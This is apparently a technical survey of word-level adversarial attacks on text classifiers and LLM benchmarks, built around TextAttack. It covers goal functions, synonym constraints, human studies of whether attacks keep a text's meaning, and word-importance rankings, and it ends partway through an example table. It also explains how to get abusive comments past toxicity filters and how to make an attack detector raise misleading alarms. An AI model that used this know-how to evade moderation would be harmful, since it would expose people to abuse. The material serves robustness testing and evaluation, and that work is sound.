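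TextAttack also has a goal called LogitSum, which is meant to lower a model's overall confidence by reducing the sum of its logits. That doesn't work for a softmax classifier, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A film review with logits of 4.6 and 0 is 99% positive, and so is one with logits of −5.4 and −10, although the sum drops from 4.6 to −15.4. The goal makes more sense for a sigmoid model whose labels all mark kinds of toxicity, because lowering any logit lowers that label's score. The alternative setting, which succeeds once the first logit is below 0.5, also needs care because a logit of 0.5 corresponds to a sigmoid score of 0.62.

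TextAttack took its input reduction goal from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). By default, the goal is to cut a text to one word while keeping the predicted label. Reducing the positive review "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Perfect" would be unremarkable, but if the model still gave "positive" a 99% probability when the input was only "by", something would be wrong with its confidence.

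A high success rate is weak evidence of such a fault, because the model must give every input some label. Suppose each word of a 20-word review, given to the model alone, had an even chance of getting the original label. The probability that no word got it would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Almost every review would therefore contain a word that keeps the label, though a greedy search might not find it. A success test is more informative if it also requires the model's confidence to stay near its original level. A person should then check whether the remaining words justify the label.

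### Goals that involve two models

Two papers from 2025 define success by the outputs of more than one model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) edits questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The attack succeeds on a question if the edit makes a chosen target model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, while every reference model answers correctly both before and after the edit.

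Dubrovsky and colleagues used an ordinary untargeted goal function for the target model and put the other requirements into a constraint that accepts an edited version only if the target is wrong and the reference models are right. If a search applies this constraint after every edit, it can't combine several edits that each lower the target's confidence a little, because the constraint rejects any version that the target still answers correctly. A constraint on the reference models alone would avoid this.

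Without the constraint, BAE cut the accuracy of the target, Mistral-7B, from 59% to 47% on 285 questions, and the accuracy of two reference models fell by five and six points. With the constraint, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 46%, while one reference model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's rose by two points. The constraint discards edits that harm the reference models, which largely guarantees their stability, so the result doesn't show that a fourth model would be unaffected. Some of the paper's other results with the constraint are hard to interpret because they compare accuracy on college chemistry questions after the attack with accuracy on all subjects before it.

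The results without the constraint are more useful for comparing classifiers. When BAE attacked Qwen2-7B, that model lost 22 points on the edited questions, while the other two lost eight and nine, even though the edits were not chosen to spare them. Adversarial examples found against one model tend to exaggerate its weakness relative to others, so a fair comparison requires attacking each model separately.

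Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a language model to write selective paraphrases, which they scored with a weighted combination of changing the target's result and keeping the reference models' answers the same. In one experiment they tried to raise the target's accuracy instead of lowering it. This worked only when the target's weight was 0.95, and one reference model lost 16 points while the target gained five. As in ToxicTrap's sum, success on one part of the goal offset failure on another.

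*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) combines a text classifier with an attack detector, a second model that flags texts an attacker seems to have edited. The attack aims to make the moderators who would check flagged texts distrust the detector. It succeeds if the detector flags the text, the classifier still gives the correct label, and the text keeps its meaning for a reader.

RedHerring removes each word separately to measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Starting at the word with the largest drop, it inserts a word next to it, chosen from a language model's suggestions. For each suggestion, it checks the labels from the classifier and the detector, and stops if only the detector's label has changed. If no suggestion succeeds, it keeps the one that moved the detector's score furthest and continues with the next word. Unlike ToxicTrap's pseudocode, the attack tests every candidate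 for success, but its fallback ranks candidates by the detector's score alone and could keep one that the classifier mislabels.

Rusert also ran the attack without the condition on the classifier. The comparison below uses film reviews and a detector called FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags a text if the classifier's confidence then drops. The figures are averages over three classifiers.

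| Success test | Change in detector accuracy | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong, classifier right | −70 points | +10 points |
| Detector wrong | −74 points | −7 points |

When the attack also had to keep the classifier's prediction correct, its effect on the detector fell by only four points. Attacking a detector alone would therefore not show whether its alarms coincide with real classification errors, which a moderator needs to know.

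It's debatable whether the detector is wrong in these cases. Rusert counts an alarm on a RedHerring text as a false positive, even though an attacker edited the text. The alarm is correct if the detector is meant to find edited texts, but false if it is meant to find texts that have fooled the classifier. Anyone who reports a false positive rate for an attack detector should say which of these it is meant to find.

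Rusert proposed a defence that takes the classifier's confidence into account before accepting an alarm. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring versions of news stories rose from 35% to 83%, while its accuracy on texts edited by PWWS fell from 97% to 89%. The defence works because RedHerring's goal function doesn't include lowering the classifier's confidence. An attacker could add that aim, so a fair test of the defence would include an attack that also tries to lower confidence.

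### Writing and testing a new goal function

A custom goal function in TextAttack needs code that processes the model's outputs, tests for success, computes the score and names the type of result. The following order helps avoid the mistakes described above.

1. Describe the harmful outcome in plain words, such as "the filter publishes an abusive comment", and decide which inputs the attack should start from.
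2. Write a wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns the model's outputs in a fixed format. For a goal that involves two models, the wrapper can return both outputs together. The tester should then count each query as two predictions.
3. Convert the outputs to probabilities exactly once, in either the wrapper or the goal function.
4. Write the success test from the plain description, without using the score.
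5. Choose a score that rises as the text gets closer to success, and check whether a failure can outrank a success.

Most errors show up in unit tests that supply made-up outputs, which need neither a model nor a search. These tests suit ToxicTrap's multi-label goal with the shortfall score:

| Made-up outputs | Expected result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive comment with "benign" at 0.02 and "insult" at 0.97 | Failure | A reversed success test |
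| Text A | Failure | A success test based on the total score |
| Text B | Success, with a higher score than A | A score that lets one label make up for another |
| All six labels at exactly 0.5 | Failure | "At least" in place of "more than" |
| All six labels at 0 | Failure | A missing condition on the benign label |
| The same text alone and in a batch | The same score both times | Processing that depends on the other texts |

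The test in the first row, if adapted to named entities, would have shown that the code for suppressing names was reversed. A test with an empty output would also be useful for that task, since a model that finds no names may return an empty list.

Hand-picked cases can miss unusual combinations, so it also helps to generate, say, 10,000 sets of six random label scores between 0 and 1. About one in 64, or roughly 156, will be successes that can be compared with the failures. The test should confirm that every success outranks every failure, and that lowering a toxic label's score never lowers the goal function's score. QData's package has 43 tests for the logic of its goal function alone.

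The last check runs a complete attack on a toy model for which a successful edit is known. The model could turn "insult" on whenever a text contains "fool", and the transformation could replace "fool" with "clown". The attack should find that edit, and querying the model again with the returned text should confirm that it passes the success test. On the real model, a large share of skipped inputs may mean that the success test is reversed, because the library then treats unedited texts as having already met the goal.

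## Deciding which edits are allowed, and testing whether readers accept them

The transformation and the constraints are meant to keep a text's original label correct, but studies with human readers have found that they often fail to do so. Stricter constraints have cut one attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

### Where replacements come from

TextFooler finds replacements with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar sentences. These include opposites, because "good" and "bad" both fit in front of "film", so counter-fitting then moves known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. TextFooler takes the 50 words whose vectors are nearest to the original word's. These 50 words are the same in every sentence, even when the original word's meaning changes. Jin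 and colleagues found an example in their own results, where the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

PWWS uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The attack accepts synonyms from every sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". The sense that fits has "commend" as a synonym, but "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news stories. Only 20% came from the original word's sense in its sentence, while 75% came from another sense. Sense errors are clearly common, although some of the mismatches may read well enough, since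 software assigned the senses and WordNet separates some meanings very finely.

HowNet is a dictionary that breaks each word's meaning into sememes, the smallest units of meaning. The SememePSO attack treats words with the same sememes as interchangeable, but swapping them can also change a sentence's meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which SememePSO changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the deepest movies".

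A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict missing words from the words around them, so its suggestions suit the sentence but may not keep the original word's meaning. For example, "dog" and "cat" fit equally well in "I like the ___". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves the original word in place and takes BERT's most probable predictions for that position as candidates. (Chiang and Lee class BERT-Attack with the methods that hide the word, but Li and colleagues explicitly rejected that approach.) One pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. If BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the most fluent combinations. For sentiment classifiers, it also removes antonyms using a synonym dictionary.

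Li and colleagues conceded that the remaining candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words. One of their showcase examples is also doubtful. The task is to decide how "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" relates to an earlier sentence. When the attack changed that sentence from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "neutral". "Neutral" is defensible for the edited pair, since many rooms having balconies doesn't rule out that all of them do.

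BAE, published the same year by Garg and Ramakrishnan, also takes its candidates from BERT, and some versions insert new words as well as replacing old ones.

Chiang and Lee counted how many real synonyms these methods propose. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, they generated 30 candidates with each method and sorted them with WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

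| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

WordNet is a strict test, because a word outside its synonym sets can still suit a particular sentence. The counts also cover candidates before any constraint has removed the worst ones. Even so, an attack that starts from these lists depends almost entirely on its constraints to preserve meaning.

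Character edits don't require a synonym. An attack can insert or delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or substitute a homoglyph, a character that looks almost the same but has a different code. Readers usually recognise the intended word, so they still understand the text, but it may look careless or suspicious. A spelling checker can undo many of these edits. If most of an attack's successes come from homoglyphs, the weakness may lie in how the system prepares its input rather than in what the classifier has learned about language.

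### More candidates bring more successes

Bespalov and colleagues compared several sources of synonyms on their multi-label toxicity detector, with the search method and constraints held fixed.

| Source of replacements | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 87.7% | 37 |
| 5 nearest embedding neighbours | 84.3% | 32 |
| 20 nearest embedding neighbours | 95.9% | 44 |
| 50 nearest embedding neighbours | 97.9% | 67 |
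| 20 suggestions from a masked language model | 92.7% | 41 |

Increasing the number of neighbours from 20 to 50 raised the success rate by two points but required about 50% more queries, so Bespalov and colleagues recommended 20. On a harder target, a classifier of offensive tweets, the same increase raised success from 66.7% to 70.0% and almost doubled the queries. Adding character edits to the 20 neighbours raised success on the multi-label detector to 98.8% with only five or six more queries.

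These success rates include attacks that succeeded by removing the abuse. In attacks on the tweet classifier, the masked model replaced one insult with "child" and another with "wolf", while WordNet replaced an insult with "fatigue", a synonym for an unrelated sense of the word. Embedding neighbours were mostly other insults, so the ranking in the table probably understates the advantage of embeddings for this task.

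### The constraints

Part-of-speech constraints require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. ToxicTrap wrote "bollocks arena tour" without such a constraint and "lousy arena tour" with one. The constraint left the success rate on the multi-label detector unchanged at 98.8% and saved about eight queries per text, because the attack no longer tried unsuitable words. Many attacks apply the constraint loosely. The version of TextFooler in TextAttack lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which may be why errors such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle" (for "biking") pass the check.

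Other rules limit which words an attack can change. TextFooler doesn't change stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "when". TextAttack's list for the attack also includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't delete or swap those negations. But "hardly" is not on the list, and TextFooler changed a lukewarm review from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which made BERT 99.8% sure that it was positive. TextFooler also changes each word at most once. If it could edit a word repeatedly, "film" might become "picture" and then "photograph", with each step looking reasonable. On tasks with sentence pairs, TextAttack's version edits only the second sentence.

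A cap on the share of words changed keeps most of the text intact. BERT-Attack allows up to 40%. Bespalov and colleagues list a limit of 10% for ToxicTrap but report that it changed about 19% of the words in tweets on average, so either the limit rounds up for short texts or it did not apply to those tests. Comparing a stated cap with the reported average can catch such discrepancies before anyone relies on the cap.

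#### Word similarity

The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v. It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some attacks limit the distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, the two rules are equivalent, because

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

A minimum cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a maximum distance of 1, and a minimum cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45. Testers can use this conversion to compare attacks whose papers use different measures.

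The published threshold for TextFooler is unreliable. Jin and colleagues gave it as 0.7, and later papers repeated it, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reported 0.5. TextAttack's version of the attack also uses 0.5. According to a comment in its source code, analysis of the released TextFooler code and some test results pointed to that value. Results labelled "TextFooler" may therefore come from two attacks of different strictness, so a report should state the threshold as well as the name.

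#### Sentence similarity

A sentence encoder converts a whole passage into one vector, so the same kind of comparison can show whether an edit has shifted the passage's meaning. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. According to TextAttack's source code, the released TextFooler code left out the division by π. It required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ could be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The correct formula gives 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841 for that angle, and TextAttack uses this as its threshold. If the original code had divided by π, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and filtered out very little.

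Two other settings weaken the check. TextAttack compares only a window of 15 words around the edit and skips texts shorter than the window, so a five-word film review gets no sentence check. It also compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so a series of small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When Jin and colleagues removed the check, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 6.2%, instead of 11.5%, and chose odder words. In "like a south of the border melrose place", it replaced "place" with "mise", whereas with the check it chose "spot".

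#### How much the thresholds matter

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, ran four attacks on the same BERT news classifier. They then repeated the attacks that had no word-similarity constraint, this time requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Minimum sentence similarity (cosine) | Success rate | Success rate with word similarity of at least 0.5 |
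|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | 0.878 | 85.0% | Already required |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT suggestions | 0.2 | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| BAE | 50 BERT suggestions | 0.936 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE both choose from about 50 suggestions by BERT, yet their success rates differ by 65 points. Hauser and colleagues described the two as similar apart from the sentence threshold. Adding TextFooler's word threshold to PWWS and BERT-Attack eliminated about three quarters of their successes (last column).

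#### Grammar checking

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, applies thousands of hand-written rules. Morris and colleagues ran it on successful adversarial examples and found that 50% of those from TextFooler and 32% of those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm had more errors than the original texts. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". An attack can use LanguageTool as a constraint by rejecting any edit that adds an error.

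LanguageTool can pass text that contains grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee found that it misses most wrong verb forms. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) compared it with human readers. The readers reported errors not present in the originals in 41% of adversarial texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 18%.

### Asking readers whether the meaning survives

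The papers that introduced these attacks included reassuring human studies. Jin and colleagues had two judges compare TextFooler's adversarial texts with the originals, scoring 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" and 0 for "dissimilar". The average for film reviews was 0.91. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues reported an average meaning score of 3.9 for edited long film reviews and 4.1 for unedited ones.

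Morris and colleagues objected to asking readers whether two passages are similar, because people tend to say yes if the passages share most of their words, even when one changed word alters the meaning. They instead showed readers both versions with the differences highlighted and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". They collected ten answers for each text and proposed an average of 4, "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. Some edits clearly altered the meaning, as when TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

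In a separate test, readers saw original and edited film reviews in random order and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 81% of the original reviews and 57% of the altered ones, so 43% of the altered reviews passed as natural.

#### Tightening TextFooler until readers agree

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that match human judgement. They first asked readers whether one word could generally replace another without changing the meaning of a sentence, grouped the answers by the words' cosine similarity, and chose a word threshold of 0.9. They then generated adversarial examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had readers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. The study measured sentence similarity with a version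 of BERT trained for that purpose, so the 0.98 threshold doesn't apply to the Universal Sentence Encoder in the original TextFooler, whose scores follow a different scale.

The new attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but uses these two thresholds and rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error. The next table shows its effect on BERT classifiers. The last column gives the success rate of TFAdjusted without its word-similarity constraint.

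| Data | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Success without the word constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
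| MultiNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

Tightening the constraints lowered attack success by 71 to 88 points. The word threshold had by far the largest effect. On short film reviews, removing it raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of raising the word threshold, because Morris and colleagues removed the constraint instead of returning it to TextFooler's 0.5, which is how success on long reviews could exceed TextFooler's own. Readers also found the tightened edits harder to spot and guessed correctly only 59% of the time.

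The tightened attack produces better examples on the whole, but some of its successes would still be rejected if inspected individually. An average rating above 4 can include unacceptable edits, and the Yelp reviews averaged slightly below 4.

Invalid examples also cause a problem when developers train on them, because each one enters the training set with its original label, even if that label is now wrong. From the same 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler generated 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted generated 825. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack. Results varied so much between training runs that Morris and colleagues suggested the robustness gain Jin and colleagues had reported might have come from training a single model that happened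 to do well.

### How many adversarial examples are valid?

Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. They showed raters single replacements with some surrounding text and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the meaning was preserved. The threshold for a valid replacement was an average of 5 ("somewhat agree"). By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

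Most adversarial examples contain several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted an example as valid only if all of them were. They estimated the share of valid examples as

p(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of single replacements that raters accept. With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. Averaged over the number of words that TextFooler actually changed, the result was about 4%.

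The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledged is not true. They thought the estimate was too high anyway, because readers are less likely to accept a text with many changes. But it could also be too low, because some texts contain mostly words with good synonyms and others contain few. If good replacements all clustered in the same texts, roughly 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid, rather than 4%. The estimate shouldn't replace ratings of complete texts, which would settle the question.

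#### Whether readers still give the old label

An edit can change a word's meaning and still be valid for testing a classifier, as long as the original label remains correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative, using original texts and the output of nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the adversarial examples. The 17-point difference measures the damage better than the 28% of adversarial examples that readers mislabelled, because some reviews are ambiguous even before editing.

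Sorting the attacks by their source of replacements reveals a pattern:

| Source of replacements | Share of adversarial examples with the expected label |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | IGA 87.5%, Kuleshov 86.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, FGA 84.2% |
| WordNet | PWWS 74.8% |
| HowNet | PSO 63.5% |
| Masked language models | BERT-Attack 71.1%, BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4% |

The four attacks that use embeddings were the only ones whose results did not differ significantly from those for unedited reviews. Two of them use genetic algorithms and two use greedy search, so the search method is unlikely to explain the pattern. Readers labelled the output of BAE and CLARE correctly only slightly more often than chance. The attacks also differ in their constraints, but the result agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that embeddings produce more true synonyms and no antonyms. Counter-fitting separates words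 like "good" and "bad", the most important distinction in a sentiment task.

Readers were far more critical of the wording. They thought a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial examples, compared with 21% of the originals, and rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.1 out of 4. They were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether they gave the expected label. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of editing, with up to 40% of the words changed, so heavily edited texts were probably more common in the study than in an ordinary attack.

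These results reconcile most of the disagreement about TextFooler. A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, particularly if it is long. Mozes and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". The edited sentence is praise on its own, but readers who saw the full review gave it the most negative rating possible because the rest of the text was clearly negative. The classifier was therefore wrong to label the review positive.

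The right standard depends on the system under test. For a sentiment classifier that only produces statistics, only the label matters. If the concern is abusive messages reaching people, the edited message also has to remain abusive and understandable, though odd wording may not matter. Phishing emails have to look natural as well, or their targets won't believe them.

#### Whether people can do better

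If valid word replacements that fool a model exist but algorithms choose them badly, people should be able to find better ones. Mozes and colleagues tested this by having 43 crowdworkers attack a film-review classifier by replacing individual words. After each change, the workers saw the model's confidence and highlights on the words that influenced it most. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar, and they tried at least 15 versions of each review.

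The workers changed the model's prediction on 48.8% of 170 reviews. A separate group of readers then judged the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the workers' successful examples kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic algorithm and 82% each for BAE and SememePSO. Most comparisons showed no significant difference in how natural the texts sounded to readers. The workers' one clear advantage was efficiency, as their successful attacks that kept the sentiment took an average of 11 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

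The 58% figure is surprisingly low, given the instructions. With live feedback, workers may have kept editing until the prediction changed, even if that meant changing the sentiment. The study offers little support for the idea that people would find many valid replacements that algorithms miss. The type of text also matters, since TextFooler and BAE both did better on the long reviews here than on the short ones that Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

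### The dispute over strict limits

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues agreed that BERT is much more robust than its reputation suggests, and presented evidence that the attacks succeed because the altered text is unfamiliar to it. When they trained BERT on reviews with randomly replaced words, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90% to 30%.

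Berger and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same strict thresholds. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, their average was 0.72 permitted neighbours per word. The average is 2.63 among words that have at least one, so only about 27% of the vocabulary has any permitted replacement. Checks on part of speech and sentence similarity reduce the options further. If five words in a 20-word review have three permitted replacements each, the search space contains 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 texts, compared with 6.7 × 10²⁰ if every word had ten. Berger and colleagues argued that one can't learn much about search methods from a test with so few options. They also considered the models very brittle, because a choice among about three close neighbours was often enough to change a prediction.

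The two positions conflict less than they seem to. With a success rate of 10.6%, very close synonyms seldom fool the model, and the rate may be low partly because many words have no such synonyms. It doesn't measure how the model would respond to rewritten phrases or a different word order. Morris and colleagues themselves left open how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 also rejects good edits. Hauser and colleagues criticised it for this reason, though they agreed that most attacks are invalid. In their data, raters were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity, but accepted some well below 0.9. A threshold low enough to admit all of these would also admit bad ones. Attack results therefore tend to overstate a model's weakness when the limits are loose and can understate it when they are strict.

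Testers can get a more useful answer by running the attack with both loose and strict limits, keeping everything else the same, and having people check a random sample of the successes. Suppose the loose attack succeeds on 80% of inputs, the strict one succeeds on 12%, and readers accept 60 of 100 successes from the loose attack. The estimated rate of valid success for the loose attack is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, with a margin of about eight points either way because the sample is small. The real vulnerability may be higher, because on the inputs where readers rejected the result, the attack stopped at an invalid edit without searching for a valid one.

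The design of the reader study also affects its results. Readers should label the edited text before they see the original, because seeing the original would reveal the expected label. Asking whether the edits changed the meaning works better after labeling, with both versions side by side and the changes highlighted. The study should include unedited texts, both to conceal which texts are edited and to measure how often readers disagree with the dataset's labels.

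### Language models as writers and judges of edits

In 2020 Morris and colleagues expected that better paraphrasing models would take attacks beyond synonyms, and that better measures of similarity would make the checks more rigorous. Current language models can attempt both tasks. They can infer from context that "recommend" expresses praise, and can rewrite a whole phrase when no single synonym fits, as in the selective paraphrases that Dubrovsky and colleagues generated in 2025. Such edits enlarge the search space without lowering a word-similarity threshold, which would partly answer Berger and colleagues' complaint. But a fluent paraphrase can leave out a qualification or soften an insult, and its fluency makes the change easier for a reviewer to miss.

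A tester can use a language model to check whether the original label still applies after an edit, which cosine similarity can't show. The tester can put the question in terms of the actual task, such as whether a message still reports a gas leak. But if most of the candidates are bad, even a judge with good overall accuracy can let through more bad edits than good ones. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 candidate edits are acceptable, roughly the share of synonyms that Chiang and Lee found among embedding neighbours. A judge that accepts 90% of the good edits and 10% of the bad ones would pass 36 good edits and 96 bad ones, so nearly three quarters of the permitted edits would be invalid.

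The search makes this problem worse by favouring edits that change the meaning, since those are also the most likely to change the victim model's prediction. A judge should therefore be tested on successful adversarial examples that people have already labelled, not on randomly chosen pairs of sentences. It should also be a different model from the victim, preferably from another family. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the victim will assign the same wrong label, treat the edit as a change in meaning, and discard the adversarial examples that the test is meant to find.

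## Ranking the words by importance

Ranked greedy search goes through the words of an input once, starting with those that seem to matter most to the prediction. It needs an importance score for every word before it makes its first edit. On short texts, computing these scores can take more queries than making the edits.

### Five rankings and their costs

Yoo and colleagues compared the five rankings in the table. As before, F_y(x) is the probability of the correct label y for the original text x. J is the victim model's loss, and eᵢ is the model's vector for word i. The input has W words with T possible replacements each.

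| Ranking | Importance of word i | Queries | Queries for W = 20, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | Sᵢ = F_y(x) − F_y(x with word i replaced by the unknown token) | W | 20 |
| Deletion | F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i) | W | 20 |
| Weighted saliency (PWWS) | softmax(S)ᵢ × Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the largest fall in F_y that any replacement of word i causes | W(T + 1) | 220 |
| Gradient norm | ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖ | One forward and one backward pass | 1, plus the backward pass |
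| Random order | None | 0 | 0 |

The unknown token is a placeholder for words outside a model's vocabulary. Replacing a word with it keeps the other words in position, whereas deleting the word shifts them and can break the grammar. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that removing a word alters the context and makes the importance estimates inaccurate. In all 15 comparisons by Yoo and colleagues, the success rates of replacement and deletion were within 1.6 points of each other.

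#### TextFooler's two cases

TextFooler deletes words, but Jin and colleagues gave extra weight to a deletion that changes the predicted label. With x₋ᵢ for the text without word i, the importance is

F_y(x) − F_y(x₋ᵢ), if the label stays y

[F_y(x) − F_y(x₋ᵢ)] + [F_r(x₋ᵢ) − F_r(x)], if the label changes to a rival r

With two labels, the second bracket equals the first, so the importance doubles. This never changes the order, because a deletion that flips the label already lowers the original label's probability more than one that doesn't.

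With three or more labels, TextFooler's bonus for deletions that flip the label can change the order of the words. Suppose the correct label starts with a probability of 0.80 and the other two with 0.10 each. Deleting one word changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and deleting another changes them to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.06. The first deletion lowers the correct label's probability more, by 0.40 against 0.36. But the second flips the label, so the rival label's gain of 0.40 is added to that word's importance, which rises to 0.76 and ranks it first. TextAttack ranks words by the goal function's score alone, so with an ordinary untargeted goal its order can differ from TextFooler's published ranking on these tasks. Its greedy search also replaces words with the unknown token by default instead of deleting them, and a comment in the code attributes that setting to TextFooler.

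#### Weighted saliency

A word can be important even if no available replacement hurts the prediction. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) therefore multiplies the saliency Sᵢ, which measures how much the prediction depends on the word, by the gain Gᵢ, which measures how much the best available replacement hurts the prediction.

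The gain affects the order far more than the saliency does. Softmax turns the saliencies into weights, and the ratio of two words' weights is e^(Sᵢ − Sⱼ). Two saliencies can differ by at most 1, so one weight can be at most 2.7 times another. A typical difference of 0.1 makes one weight only 11% larger than the other, whereas gains can easily differ by a factor of ten. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) drops the saliency and ranks words by their best replacement alone, which should often give a similar order.

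TextAttack departs from the published formula here too, multiplying the weight by the score after the best replacement, 1 − F_y, instead of by the gain. This adds 1 − F_y(x) to the gain of every word that has a replacement. The added amount is negligible if the model starts at 99% confidence, but at 60% it is 0.40, which gives the saliency more influence.

#### Gradients

The gradient ranking resembles a method for displaying which words a prediction depends on, as Yoo and colleagues noted. HotFlip also uses gradients, but to estimate the effect of a specific swap. For changing character a to b in some position, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated the rise in loss as

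∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters in that position's list of zeros and ones. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, this covers almost 14,000 possible swaps.

For a model that takes words as input, the same estimate becomes (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the vectors of the old and new words and g is the gradient with respect to the old word's vector. This product cannot exceed ‖e_b − e_a‖ × ‖g‖, so ‖g‖ is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise when the word's vector moves slightly. Ranking words by ‖g‖ ignores direction, so a word can rank first even if none of its synonyms lies in a direction that raises the loss. HotFlip avoids this problem by estimating the change in loss for each available swap, which selects the word and its replacement together.

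### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A slow start but wonderful acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and that replacing a word with the unknown token has the same effect as deleting it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Probability without the word | Importance by deletion | Best gain from a replacement | Weighted saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
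| wonderful | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.06 ("marvellous") | 0.014 |
| acting | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 ("performing") | 0.080 |
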